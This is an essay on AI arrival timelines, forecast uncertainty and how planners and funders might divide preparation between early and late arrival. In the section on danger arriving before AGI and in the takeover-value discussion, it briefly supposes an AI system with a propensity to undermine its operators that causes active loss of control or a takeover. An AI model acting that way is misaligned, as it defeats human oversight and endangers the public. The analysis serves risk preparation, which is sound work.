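A timeline is a probability distribution over the years in which a stated level of AI might arrive, though people often give it as a single year. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines*, an essay Forethought published in early 2026, that everyone's distribution should be wide. Well-informed people disagree a lot, and anyone who is sure of a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI resembling a country full of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it comes this century.

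Individual forecasters are very unsure too, including those with a reputation for short timelines. Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on a well-known scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. But he gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving within about a year and a 10 percent chance of taking more than 25 years. Ord's own median, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

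Ord thinks a policymaker who understood Kokotajlo's distribution would say that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, that it could be next year or six presidential terms away, and that there is a one in five chance that even this range is wrong. That summary makes the forecast sound slightly less informative than it is, but it is better than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

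The most likely single year can also be misleading. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in *AI 2027* in the year they thought most likely, and afterwards added a note that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that the AI would arrive by then.

Kokotajlo now works on forecasts with the AI Futures Project, which publishes full distributions and updates them every few months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August for an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so good at coding that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using it:

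| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters share a model and most of their evidence. The dates by which they see a 10 percent chance of arrival are five months apart, while their dates for a 90 percent chance are 40 years apart. So they agree that it could happen very soon and disagree mainly about how long it might take if it doesn't.

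The project's timelines became much shorter in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

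The team published this update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Most of the several methods it tried pointed to 2027 or 2028, but this is weaker support than it looks because the methods rely on much of the same evidence about Anthropic. METR itself wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Other people have become more worried too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, but that many others are sceptical.

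### Shares of people are not probabilities

In the security practitioners' survey, 80 percent of respondents expected AGI-like systems by 2035, meaning that their best guess was 2035 or earlier. Readers can easily mistake such a share for the probability that AGI will arrive by then, but a respondent whose best guess is exactly 2035 thinks the chance is only 50 percent.

Suppose eight out of ten respondents give AGI a 55 percent chance of arriving by 2035 and the other two give it 15 percent. A headline could say that 80 percent of respondents expect AGI by 2035, but their average probability is 47 percent. Counting respondents this way can also make an early arrival look impossible. If all ten give AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2029, none of them expects it by then, but a planner who ignored the possibility would be taking a one in five risk.

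### When a measure comes too late

A measure's lead time is the time between starting it and having it work. If work begins at time *s*, the lead time is *L* and the AI arrives at time *T*, the measure is late when

*T* < *s* + *L*

If *F*(*t*) is the probability that the AI arrives by time *t*, the chance of being late is *F*(*s* + *L*).

The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave median answers of a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. A four-year programme that begins in January 2027 takes effect at the end of 2030, so it has about a one in four chance of being late, compared with one in two for a seven-year programme. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, each of the first three years of delay in starting the four-year programme adds about 8 percentage points to its chance of being late.

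Overruns have the same effect. If the four-year programme has an even chance of taking seven years instead, its overall chance of being late is 37.5 percent, halfway between the 25 percent for four years and the 50 percent for seven. Planners who use only the official schedule will therefore be too optimistic about most large programmes.

The answer also depends heavily on whose forecast the planner uses:

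| Forecast | Measure starts working | Chance that the AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders, February 2026 (AGI) | End of 2030 | 25% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 (AGI) | End of 2033 | 50% |
| Ord, early 2026 (AI that could take over) | Early 2031 | 20% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 (matches top experts) | January 2029 | 28% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 (matches top experts) | January 2033 | 63% |
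| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (automates white-collar work) | End of 2027 | 35–65% |

A measure's lead time includes everything that must happen before it has an effect. Ord's example in the Forethought essay is a book about AI risk. The author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for it to come out, and it may then take another year or more for enough people to read it. Ord puts the total at about five years. He also gives a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so he estimates that such a book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have.

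That calculation treats a late book as worthless, which is a reasonable simplification for a book, but other measures could be useful even if they were late or unfinished. A half-finished inspection agency may already have some trained inspectors when dangerous AI arrives. A law that comes two years late could still help prevent passive loss of control, which may take much longer to develop. But a shutdown system that covers only half of the relevant data centres might be close to useless. So planners need to consider both how likely a measure is to be late or unfinished and what it would be worth if it were.

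### Why a plan tied to the median slips

It may seem sensible to take the median date as a deadline and work backwards from it. But even if forecasters learn nothing else, the median moves later whenever time passes without the AI arriving. If it hasn't arrived by time *n*, the probability that it arrives by a later time *t* becomes

(*F*(*t*) − *F*(*n*)) / (1 − *F*(*n*))

Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast shows how far the median date can move if the AI doesn't arrive. According to Ord, the forecast implied a 28 percent chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next one, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later still. If the current term ends in January 2029 without the AI arriving, 72 percentage points remain. Half of that is 36, just over the 35 in the next term, so the median would move from 2030 to just after January 2033. An agency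 that had planned to be ready by the median date would appear to have gained about three years, and might well relax.

The safety leaders' answers imply that AGI has about a 12.6 percent chance a year of arriving between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. In the extreme case where that annual chance never changed, the median arrival date would always be about five years away. An agency that decided to start its four-year programme once the median was four years away would never start, even though AGI would have a 42 percent chance of arriving in any four-year period.

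This kind of slipping is not a sign that the forecasters were wrong, because someone who gave a 28 percent chance of arrival by January 2029 also gave a 72 percent chance of no arrival by then. But Ord expects some people to treat the warnings as discredited if 2027 passes without incident, because so many media outlets reported the scenario as a firm prediction.

New evidence can also move the median in either direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. In November, the team estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A plan based on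 the latest news would have seemed to leave plenty of time in February and far too little in November.

Most of the larger recent revisions have moved the forecast arrival date earlier. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters and AI experts kept underestimating progress over the previous 18 months, while company leaders overestimated it only slightly. Planners can't simply subtract a few years from the forecasts, because forecasters have presumably tried to correct for this themselves. But it is a good reason not to treat the time before the median date as safe.

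### Danger may not arrive with AGI

Most of these forecasts are about AGI or something similar, but a planner needs to know when people might lose control, and the two dates could be far apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, points out that AI could become dangerous before it counts as AGI under any definition. For example, a system might be very good at breaking into computers but bad at many ordinary jobs. If it also had a propensity to undermine its operators, and enough access to do so, it could cause an active loss of control while forecasters still disagreed about whether AGI was ten years away.

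Passive loss of control could come much later than AGI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability existing inside a company, people deploying it widely, and society changing as a result. Productivity across US manufacturing took two to four decades to rise after factories began adopting electricity. AI will probably spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but using a chatbot is very different from letting AI run a bank or a ministry. Institutions can still take decisions back from AI until they come to depend on it.

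Different measures have different deadlines. AI developers need security in place before a dangerous system exists, even if nobody plans to release it. Rules that preserve human skills in banks and hospitals might still work if they came into force several years after AGI. Using the AGI date for both would make security look less urgent than it is and might lead people to give up on the rules too early.

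### Preparation can change the date

Forecasts of AI can affect when it arrives. According to Sarma and colleagues, predictions of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed up development. They compare this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles roughly every two years, which became a target for the whole industry. But alarming forecasts can also lead governments to regulate AI or companies to delay their models, so that it arrives later than predicted.

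The AI Futures Project makes its forecasts conditional on the pace of development. Its August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is possible has to adjust the numbers. For example, if the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 50 percent without a slowdown and 20 percent with one, and there is a 40 percent chance of a slowdown, the overall chance is 38 percent (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20).

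An agency deciding whether its four-year programme will be ready in time should use the 38 percent forecast. A government deciding whether to impose the slowdown should compare the 50 percent and 20 percent forecasts, because its decision determines which one applies. Sarma and colleagues say that officials have tended to make little use of forecasts partly because a single probability doesn't show how their choices would change it. They recommend asking forecasters for conditional probabilities instead.

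Past preparation is also hard to judge by its results. If a forecast of AGI by 2030 leads to a slowdown and AGI then arrives in 2036, the slowdown may have caused the delay. The late date alone therefore doesn't show that the forecast was wrong or the slowdown unnecessary, though critics will say so and might be right.

### Less time between warning and danger

Waiting to act until AI is obviously threatening would solve the problem of an uncertain arrival date only if the time between the warning and the danger is longer than the time needed to prepare. The time between the warning and the danger may shrink if AI takes over much of the work of developing better AI.

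Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that automated research would probably speed up capabilities development more than safety research, deliberation inside the company or society's understanding of what is going on. Each new model would also be a bigger jump from the last, which would deprive people of the chance to learn from systems powerful enough to cause trouble but not a catastrophe.

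Ord's mathematics can be used to show how quickly the interval could shrink. If *A* measures an AI's capability and the rate of improvement at each level is *f*(*A*), the time it takes to get from a warning level *w* to a dangerous level *d* is

∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), taken from *w* to *d*

Suppose an AI's capability, *A*, starts at 1, a clear warning appears at 10, and the danger begins at 100. If capability improves at a rate of *A* per year, growth is exponential, and it takes 2.3 years to reach the warning and another 2.3 years to reach the danger. If the rate is *A*² per year, it takes about 11 months to reach the warning and only 33 more days to reach the danger. Early progress on the second path would look fast but manageable, and almost any measure that began at the warning would be late.

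These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody knows the right function or has a good way to measure *A*. Ord is also somewhat sceptical of the most explosive version. On the second path, capability would reach infinity within a year, which is impossible. Ord shows that even coming close to this would require the time to build each new generation of AI to fall rapidly towards zero. If developers still need three months to train and test a successor, progress can't follow that curve for long. But three months is very little time for a government to respond, and AI might go from showing warning signs to being dangerous in a single generation.

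Experts disagree about the interval between human-level AI and AI that is far beyond it at least as much as they disagree about AGI. The RAND review describes one group that expects years of visible progress in between, and another that expects AI to make years' worth of progress in months or weeks, perhaps inside a company where outsiders can't see it. A third group thinks shortages of hardware, data or ideas could stretch the interval to a decade or more. Planners therefore don't know when the warning will come or how much time it will leave.

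### RAND's advice to planners

Sarma and colleagues doubt that forecasting will remove much of this uncertainty soon. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Each influential forecasting model is usually the work of a single person or team, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results. Some inputs, such as the computing power of the human brain, are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The benchmarks meant to track progress often stop being useful within two years because the best systems all score close to the maximum.

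The review synthesizes other people's work. Language models wrote most of the draft, and the human authors checked and revised it. It rates trends in computing power and investment, and the general shift towards earlier dates, as fairly robust signals, but gives predictions of any particular year a low rating.

Its main advice is to use forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. The US military plans for a war over Taiwan without waiting for everyone to agree on how likely one is. Officials should likewise prepare for several AI futures, including very early arrival, and favour measures that would be useful in most of them, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test new systems. They should also decide in advance what evidence would make them reassess the plan. They should base security measures on what AI has been shown to do, while changes to labour policy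 can mostly wait until AI affects jobs, though governments would have to prepare some changes, such as better unemployment insurance, years ahead.

This seems like good advice, but planners still need probabilities. An agency that can fund either a two-year programme or a better seven-year one can't choose between them just by listing scenarios. Even a measure that would be useful in every scenario has to be finished first. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of the preparations they describe may not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines are right, so they recommend starting immediately and prioritising whatever can be done quickly.

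In the Forethought essay, Ord worries that ministers who hear that experts disagree will use the uncertainty as an excuse to pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider no eruption a credible outcome. He thinks waiting for the uncertainty to clear up is no better, because it probably won't until the events are under way and only crude responses are left.

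### Whether the date matters at all

Some people think the attention to dates is a distraction. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argues that people have known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe is too high and too close. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier model development until it is safe to continue. On this view, a strategy that changes with every new model is too fragile, and people should find one that works whether AGI is three years away or fifteen. An earlier essay, *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, also argues that better timelines are less useful than they seem, though still important.

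Elmore's argument is strongest against small updates. Based on the safety leaders' answers, moving the whole distribution by a month changes the chance that the four-year programme finishes late by less than one percentage point, and hardly any sensible decision depends on a difference that small. Someone who already thinks the chance of catastrophe within a few years is unacceptable also doesn't need a more precise date to conclude that something should be done.

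People who agree that something should be done still have to decide what, and that depends partly on who will be in charge when AI arrives. If Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 is right, a later US administration will probably make the decisive choices. Campaigners who expect arrival in 2028 should concentrate on persuading the people now in office, even if that means tailoring their arguments to them. By 2035 the governing party and the leading companies could be different, and the public could have much stronger views about AI, so it would make more sense to build support that doesn't depend on any particular politician.

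The date also determines which measures people can finish in time. Even a pause takes time to set up, because it requires passing a law or negotiating an agreement, and then arranging to check that companies comply. If that takes four years, the pause could easily be ready in time on Ord's distribution but would probably be too late on the AI Futures Project's latest one. Campaigners who believed the latter would need something faster, such as an emergency order or a voluntary halt by a few companies. Elmore accepts part of this, and says that a good estimate can be worth making because some policies depend more on timelines than a pause does.

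Sarma and colleagues also understate how much timing matters when they describe the choice between 2027 and 2030 as "a distinction of limited operational consequence". An agency that starts a two-year programme in January 2027 will finish too late if AGI arrives that year, but with a year to spare if it arrives in 2030. The distinction may matter little when deciding whether to take AGI seriously.

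## How to divide effort between early and late arrival

An agency choosing between a basic two-year inspection programme and a better seven-year one will regret picking the better one if AGI arrives in 2030, and the basic one if it arrives in 2040. The right choice depends on how likely each date is and how much each programme would achieve if AGI arrived then.

### The basic rule

Leverage is how much a unit of work changes the outcome if a given scenario comes true. The value of work aimed at a scenario is the scenario's probability times the work's leverage there, plus whatever the work is still worth if something else happens instead. With only two scenarios, a unit of early-focused work is worth

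*p*₁*L*₁ + *c* × *p*₂*L*₂

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of early and late arrival, *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the leverage for each, and *c* is the share of early-focused work that carries over to late arrival. Late-focused work that takes too long to help with early arrival is worth only *p*₂*L*₂.

Suppose early arrival has a 25 percent chance and a leverage of 4, while late arrival has a 75 percent chance and a leverage of 1. If work focused on one case has no value in the other, a unit of early-focused work is worth 1.00 (0.25 × 4) and a unit of late-focused work is worth 0.75 (0.75 × 1). Late arrival is three times as likely, so early-focused work is worth more only because its leverage is more than three times as high.

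A whole field still shouldn't put everything into early arrival, because extra work on a problem usually achieves less as more people join in. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of effort adds the same amount. If the field spends a share *x* of its effort on early arrival, the total value is then

1.00 × ln *x* + 0.75 × ln(1 − *x*)

This is highest when *x* is 1.00/1.75, so the best split is 57 percent for early arrival and 43 percent for late.

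The answer depends heavily on how much early-focused work carries over if AI arrives late. If 60 percent of it is still useful then, a unit of early-focused work is worth 1.45 (1.00 plus 60 percent of 0.75) before diminishing returns, almost twice as much as a unit of late-focused work. If nothing carries over and leverage is equal, late-focused work is worth three times as much as early-focused work.

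| Leverage, early and late | Carry-over | Value per unit, early-focused | Value per unit, late-focused | Best share for early-focused work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | None | 1.00 | 0.75 | 57% |
| 4 and 1 | 60% | 1.45 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 1 and 1 | None | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 1 and 1 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 63% |

The 100 percent in the second row is too strong to take literally, because it is based on the assumption that early-focused work can replace any kind of late-focused work, just less efficiently. That assumption fails for training a generation of inspectors, which no amount of testing today's models will do.

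The probabilities are the same in all four rows, yet the best share for early-focused work ranges from a quarter to all of the effort. Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones they can influence most. Anyone using the rule therefore has plenty of forecasts for the probabilities but has to guess most of the other inputs.

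### Why early arrival may offer more leverage

The main argument for higher leverage under early arrival is that fewer people will have time to help. If dangerous AI arrives in 2028, most of the people who can do anything about it are already working on it, and few governments or universities will have joined them. If it arrives in 2045, an extra researcher today may be a tiny part of the total effort.

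People also know more about the near future. Someone preparing for 2028 can guess which companies will lead and roughly how their systems will work, while someone preparing for 2045 might be working on the wrong technology in the wrong country. Early arrival is probably also more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce.

Being very worried about AI isn't enough to settle which arrival dates to prepare for. Delaney argues that people who think the overall risk is low should focus on unusually early arrival, because that is probably where much of the remaining risk lies. But people who think early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster might do more good by planning for later arrival, when their work could still make a difference.

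Few people have put numbers on leverage. One who has is tlevin (2026), whose Effective Altruism Forum post *Timelines to what?* gives the years before 2029 three times as much leverage as 2029 to 2036, and the years after 2036 a third as much. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave these three periods probabilities of about 28, 48 and 24 percent. Weighting these probabilities by leverage and rescaling them to total 100 percent gives 60, 34 and 6 percent. Someone who accepted both sets of numbers would care most about the years before 2029, even while thinking that AI will probably arrive later. But tlevin adapted the multipliers from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be completely wrong.

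### Why late arrival may matter more

In Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill argue that these arguments leave out a lot. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They look only at leverage and deliberately ignore how likely each date is.

If there is more time, people who want to reduce the risk can build up money, staff and knowledge. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. If AI research is automated later, progress afterwards would probably be slower too, which would give institutions more warning and perhaps a long period in which they could use trustworthy AI to help solve the problem.

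The note discusses the value of preventing an AI takeover, which is close to what this field calls active loss of control. That value is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Halving the risk achieves less if a dictator then uses obedient AI to rule forever. So Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of avoiding each of four further problems: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, leaders with bad values, and failures to reflect or compromise. They then multiplied the four probabilities.

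Taylor's estimates come to 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while MacAskill's come to 0.044 and 0.068. By these numbers, preventing a takeover is worth 29 or 54 percent more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027. Both rate 2045 well below 2035, mainly because they think China is more likely to lead by then and that a Chinese lead would be more likely to concentrate power in very few hands. (Taylor's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, but that doesn't change the order.)

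These numbers make the choice in the illustration above much closer. If the leverage of 4 measures only how much more risk people can remove when AI arrives early, late-focused work is worth 29 or 54 percent more than the illustration assumed, because it protects a better future. Its value per unit rises from 0.75 to 0.97 or 1.16, compared with 1.00 for early-focused work.

But this adjustment depends heavily on what a person values. Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the value of the future lies in outcomes close to the best possible, so they include hard judgements about whether people will end up with the right values. Someone who only wants to avoid extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes would use just the first two probabilities, and the advantage of 2035 over 2027 would shrink to between 4 and 6 percent. Taylor and MacAskill are also unsure of their result, and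 say they might easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on a different day.

Forethought gives different advice to different groups. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can work on takeover risk now should probably focus on early arrival. Funders should focus more on dates around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, whereas later they might be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers. People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should tentatively focus on 2045, since their work only matters if no takeover happens, and avoiding one seems more likely with more time to prepare.

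That last group includes people working on gradual disempowerment, which resembles passive loss of control. An agency could therefore reasonably plan for active loss of control to arrive early and the passive form to arrive late.

### How much early-focused work carries over

Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues for spreading effort across a wide range of possible arrival dates. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with many of its points but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. Greenblatt gave some of the usual arguments that this work has higher leverage, and added that people may think more practically about a problem they expect to face soon. Greenblatt also claimed that work focused on early arrival tends to remain useful if AI arrives late, and that the reverse is less true.

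Greenblatt also thinks early arrival is quite likely. He gives a 25 percent chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. With a 50 percent chance of early arrival and 60 percent carry-over, early-focused work is worth more than late-focused work even without extra leverage. If leverage is 1 in both scenarios, a unit of early-focused work is worth 0.80 and a unit of late-focused work 0.50.

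So a lot depends on whether 60 percent is realistic, which probably varies with the type of work. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) assumed that safety research loses about 3 percent of its value a year, which would leave 79 percent after eight years. For influence over AI developers, they assumed a half-life of 2.8 years, which would leave only about 14 percent after eight years, because other companies might have taken the lead by then. These were quick guesses, some made in only five minutes, but the difference between the two seems plausible. A good method for testing whether AI is deceiving its operators may still work on later models, while a friendly contact at an AI company is worth very little if the company goes bankrupt.

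Carry-over can even be negative. For example, a safety-minded group might expect AI so soon that it decides to build the most advanced systems itself, to ensure careful people are in charge. If the group is wrong about the date, its main effect may be to bring dangerous AI closer. Research on detecting misbehaviour is much less likely to backfire this way.

Forethought agrees that preparing for early arrival helps build a research community that can later turn to other problems. But it warns that postponing all work aimed at late arrival would have drawbacks. Greenblatt doesn't seem to want the field to neglect slow work either, since he has argued elsewhere that it should invest more in building a community of people who care about the long-term future.

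### How earlier models divided the work

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) examines what kind of work to do first. Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. Technical research done that far in advance might easily address the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness, and thought it could make specific research less than a tenth as valuable as the same work done later.

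Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. An organisation that changes direction now avoids years of going the wrong way, and someone who learns a skill now has longer to use it. Most importantly, people can recruit others, who recruit others in turn. Ord suggested that an hour of movement building might eventually produce a hundred extra hours of work. He therefore advised spending the next decade mostly on growth, skills and strategy, and leaving most direct research until later. One exception was research that must follow a long sequence of steps, because adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

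This result depends on the long wait. At a growth rate of 15 percent a year, a community becomes 66 times as large in 30 years but only twice as large in five. Nearsightedness also matters less when the danger is close. If AI is likely to arrive in the early 2030s, the same reasoning favours putting much more effort into direct work. A reader pointed out at the time that 25 to 35 years might not be so long, and that one person's work would make up a larger share of the total if AI came sooner.

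Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned that point into a formula. It compares the value of extra work on AI that arrives "soon" (S), within 20 years, with extra work on AI that arrives "later" (L), 20 to 70 years away:

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

Here *v* is the value of a little extra work, *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work would be, and *r* is all the work anyone will do on the problem before AI arrives. The last ratio is inverted because returns are logarithmic. If each doubling of work adds the same chance of success, the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/*r*, so a unit is worth ten times as much on a problem that gets a tenth of the work.

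Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median answers were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on early arrival seemed about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival, although they thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

That calculation leaves out the possibility that work today may attract more work later. In a second model, work that increases the total so far by 1 percent attracts enough further work that the total is still 1 percent larger when AI arrives. Under logarithmic returns, this adds the same chance of success whatever the date. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, because one more unit is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The median estimate was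 that the later problem had received three times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was probably between the two models.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as acknowledged in the paper's appendix. If the value of an extra unit fell with the square root of total work instead, the factor of 10 would become 3.2, and the first model would give a ratio of 1.04, or almost no difference. The inputs are also uncertain. Colleagues' estimates of how much more work the later problem would get ranged from 1.4 to 30 times.

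The probabilities have also changed since 2015, when "soon" meant before 2035. The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 had a median date of 2033 for AGI, so they would probably put the ratio of early to late probability at 1 or higher. If the other inputs stayed the same, the first model would give at least 15 and the second at least 3, both in favour of early arrival. Those inputs must have changed too, since many more people now work on the near-term problem, but late arrival no longer has the big advantage in probability that it had in 2015. Much of the current argument is about whether to prepare for dates such as 2027 or 2035, which Cotton-Barratt would have treated as a single scenario.

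Cook and Corlouer asked how quickly funders should spend their money. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money the community has set aside for AI risk and can spend it on research or influence, or save it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The funder tries to maximise the chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates.

The best schedules involved spending 5 to 35 percent of the money each year, when actual spending was at most 3 percent. If success was hard, the best rate over the rest of the decade was about 35 percent a year with a median AGI date of 2030, and about 8 percent with a median of 2040. If success was easy, the rates were about 25 and 18 percent, respectively. The higher rates are probably more relevant today, because the safety leaders' median of 2033 is seven years away, and 2030 was eight years away when the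 paper came out.

The difference between hard and easy comes from the assumption that success follows an S-shaped curve. A little more work hardly helps when people are badly unprepared, helps a lot further up the curve, and makes little difference once they are very well prepared. A funder who can reach the steep part before AI arrives should hurry, while one who can't may do better to save in the hope that AI arrives later. In most cases, though, betting on late arrival was not the better strategy in the model when early arrival was likely.

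Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their model is how it treats outside research. The funder in their model gets almost no help from universities or governments, which may be roughly right for the next few years but not for the next thirty. Their results became less extreme when they allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs. The best constant spending rate was then 4 to 6 percent a year, or about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards if the rate could change once.

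They also assumed that the money would grow by 20 percent a year at first, but savings meant for late arrival can be lost before they are needed. More than half of the $32 billion they counted in the wider effective altruism community belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the month after they published.

### One person's choice and a field's portfolio

The 57 to 43 split is advice for a whole field, not for how each person divides their time. One person does too little work to change the returns much, so they should usually specialise in whatever is most valuable at the moment.

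The most valuable work for one more person depends on how others already divide their effort. Suppose a field has 1,000 people, the best split is 57% on early arrival and 43% on late arrival, and 700 people already work on early arrival. With logarithmic returns, one more person adds 1.00/700 to the value of early-focused work or 0.75/300 to the value of late-focused work. Late-focused work is therefore worth 1.75 times as much at the margin, even though early arrival deserves more effort overall. If only 400 people worked on early arrival, one more person would add more value there.

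Nobody seems to have a good count of how many people are working on each scenario. Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk may be putting too much of their effort into early arrival, while governments and the rest of the world do too little about it. If so, a safety researcher might be right to shift effort toward late arrival, while a civil servant with the same forecast might be right to shift toward early arrival.

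The right division of effort also depends on a person's skills and career stage. Delaney suggests that people at leading AI companies and in important government jobs should focus on very short timelines, and that high-school students should focus on longer ones. A student can't do much about AI that arrives next year, however likely that is.

A master's degree illustrates the trade-off for someone in between. Suppose it takes two years, until January 2029, and makes a person 40 percent more effective afterwards. On Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, there is a 28 percent chance that AI arrives before they finish. If leverage is the same in every period, the degree barely changes the value of their work, because 72 percent of 1.4 is 1.01. With tlevin's multipliers, it cuts that value by 44 percent. Still, *Timelines to what?* argues that a degree is a fairly flexible way to prepare for late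 arrival. Researchers whose work is aimed at the late 2030s have to guess what AI will look like by then, while a trained person can adapt.

A large funder or a government can prepare for several possible arrival dates at once. Cotton-Barratt recommends a portfolio of separate efforts over a single strategy for every date. The table combines examples from Forethought and Delaney with one about a new inspection agency.

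| Kind of work | When it pays off | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy inside AI companies | Almost at once | Staff can change how a company handles its next model |
| Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques | Almost at once | Nobody has to invent anything first |
| US government policy | On almost any timeline | The US is likely to matter whether AI arrives early or late |
| Training students and growing the field | After several years | People need time to learn and gain experience |
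| A new inspection agency | After several years | It needs a law, a budget and trained staff |
| Supporting junior political candidates | After about a decade | They need time to reach more powerful offices |
| Building an AI safety community in China | After many years | It grows slowly, and China is more likely to lead if AI arrives late |

Cotton-Barratt points out that if AI doesn't arrive soon, years of preparing for early arrival will probably look like a waste, even if the decision was sensible. That may discourage people from doing this work. To avoid the kind of backlash that Ord expects if 2027 passes without incident, funders should make clear from the start that they are preparing for early arrival because it is possible, not because they expect it.

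Planners who do the early-focused work now can leave other quick tasks, such as updating technical guidance, until it is clear that AI isn't arriving early. Waiting makes much less sense for training people or building an agency, because a seven-year project that starts in 2030 would be too late even for AI that arrives in 2035.

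## Preparing for a set date

A set-date plan gives its measures calendar deadlines, even though nobody knows when the danger will arrive. Work that takes a long time is more likely to start on time if it has a deadline.

### What a date does for a plan

Suppose a government wants AI inspectors working by the end of 2030. It needs 18 months to pass a law, two years to hire and train staff, and six months for them to practise on real systems. Work on the law therefore has to start in January 2027, hiring in mid-2028 and practice in mid-2030. With these dates, the finance ministry can see which budgets will have to cover the salaries. Anyone outside the government can check in mid-2028 whether the law has passed. If it hasn't, they will know two and a half years ahead that the inspectors will probably be late.

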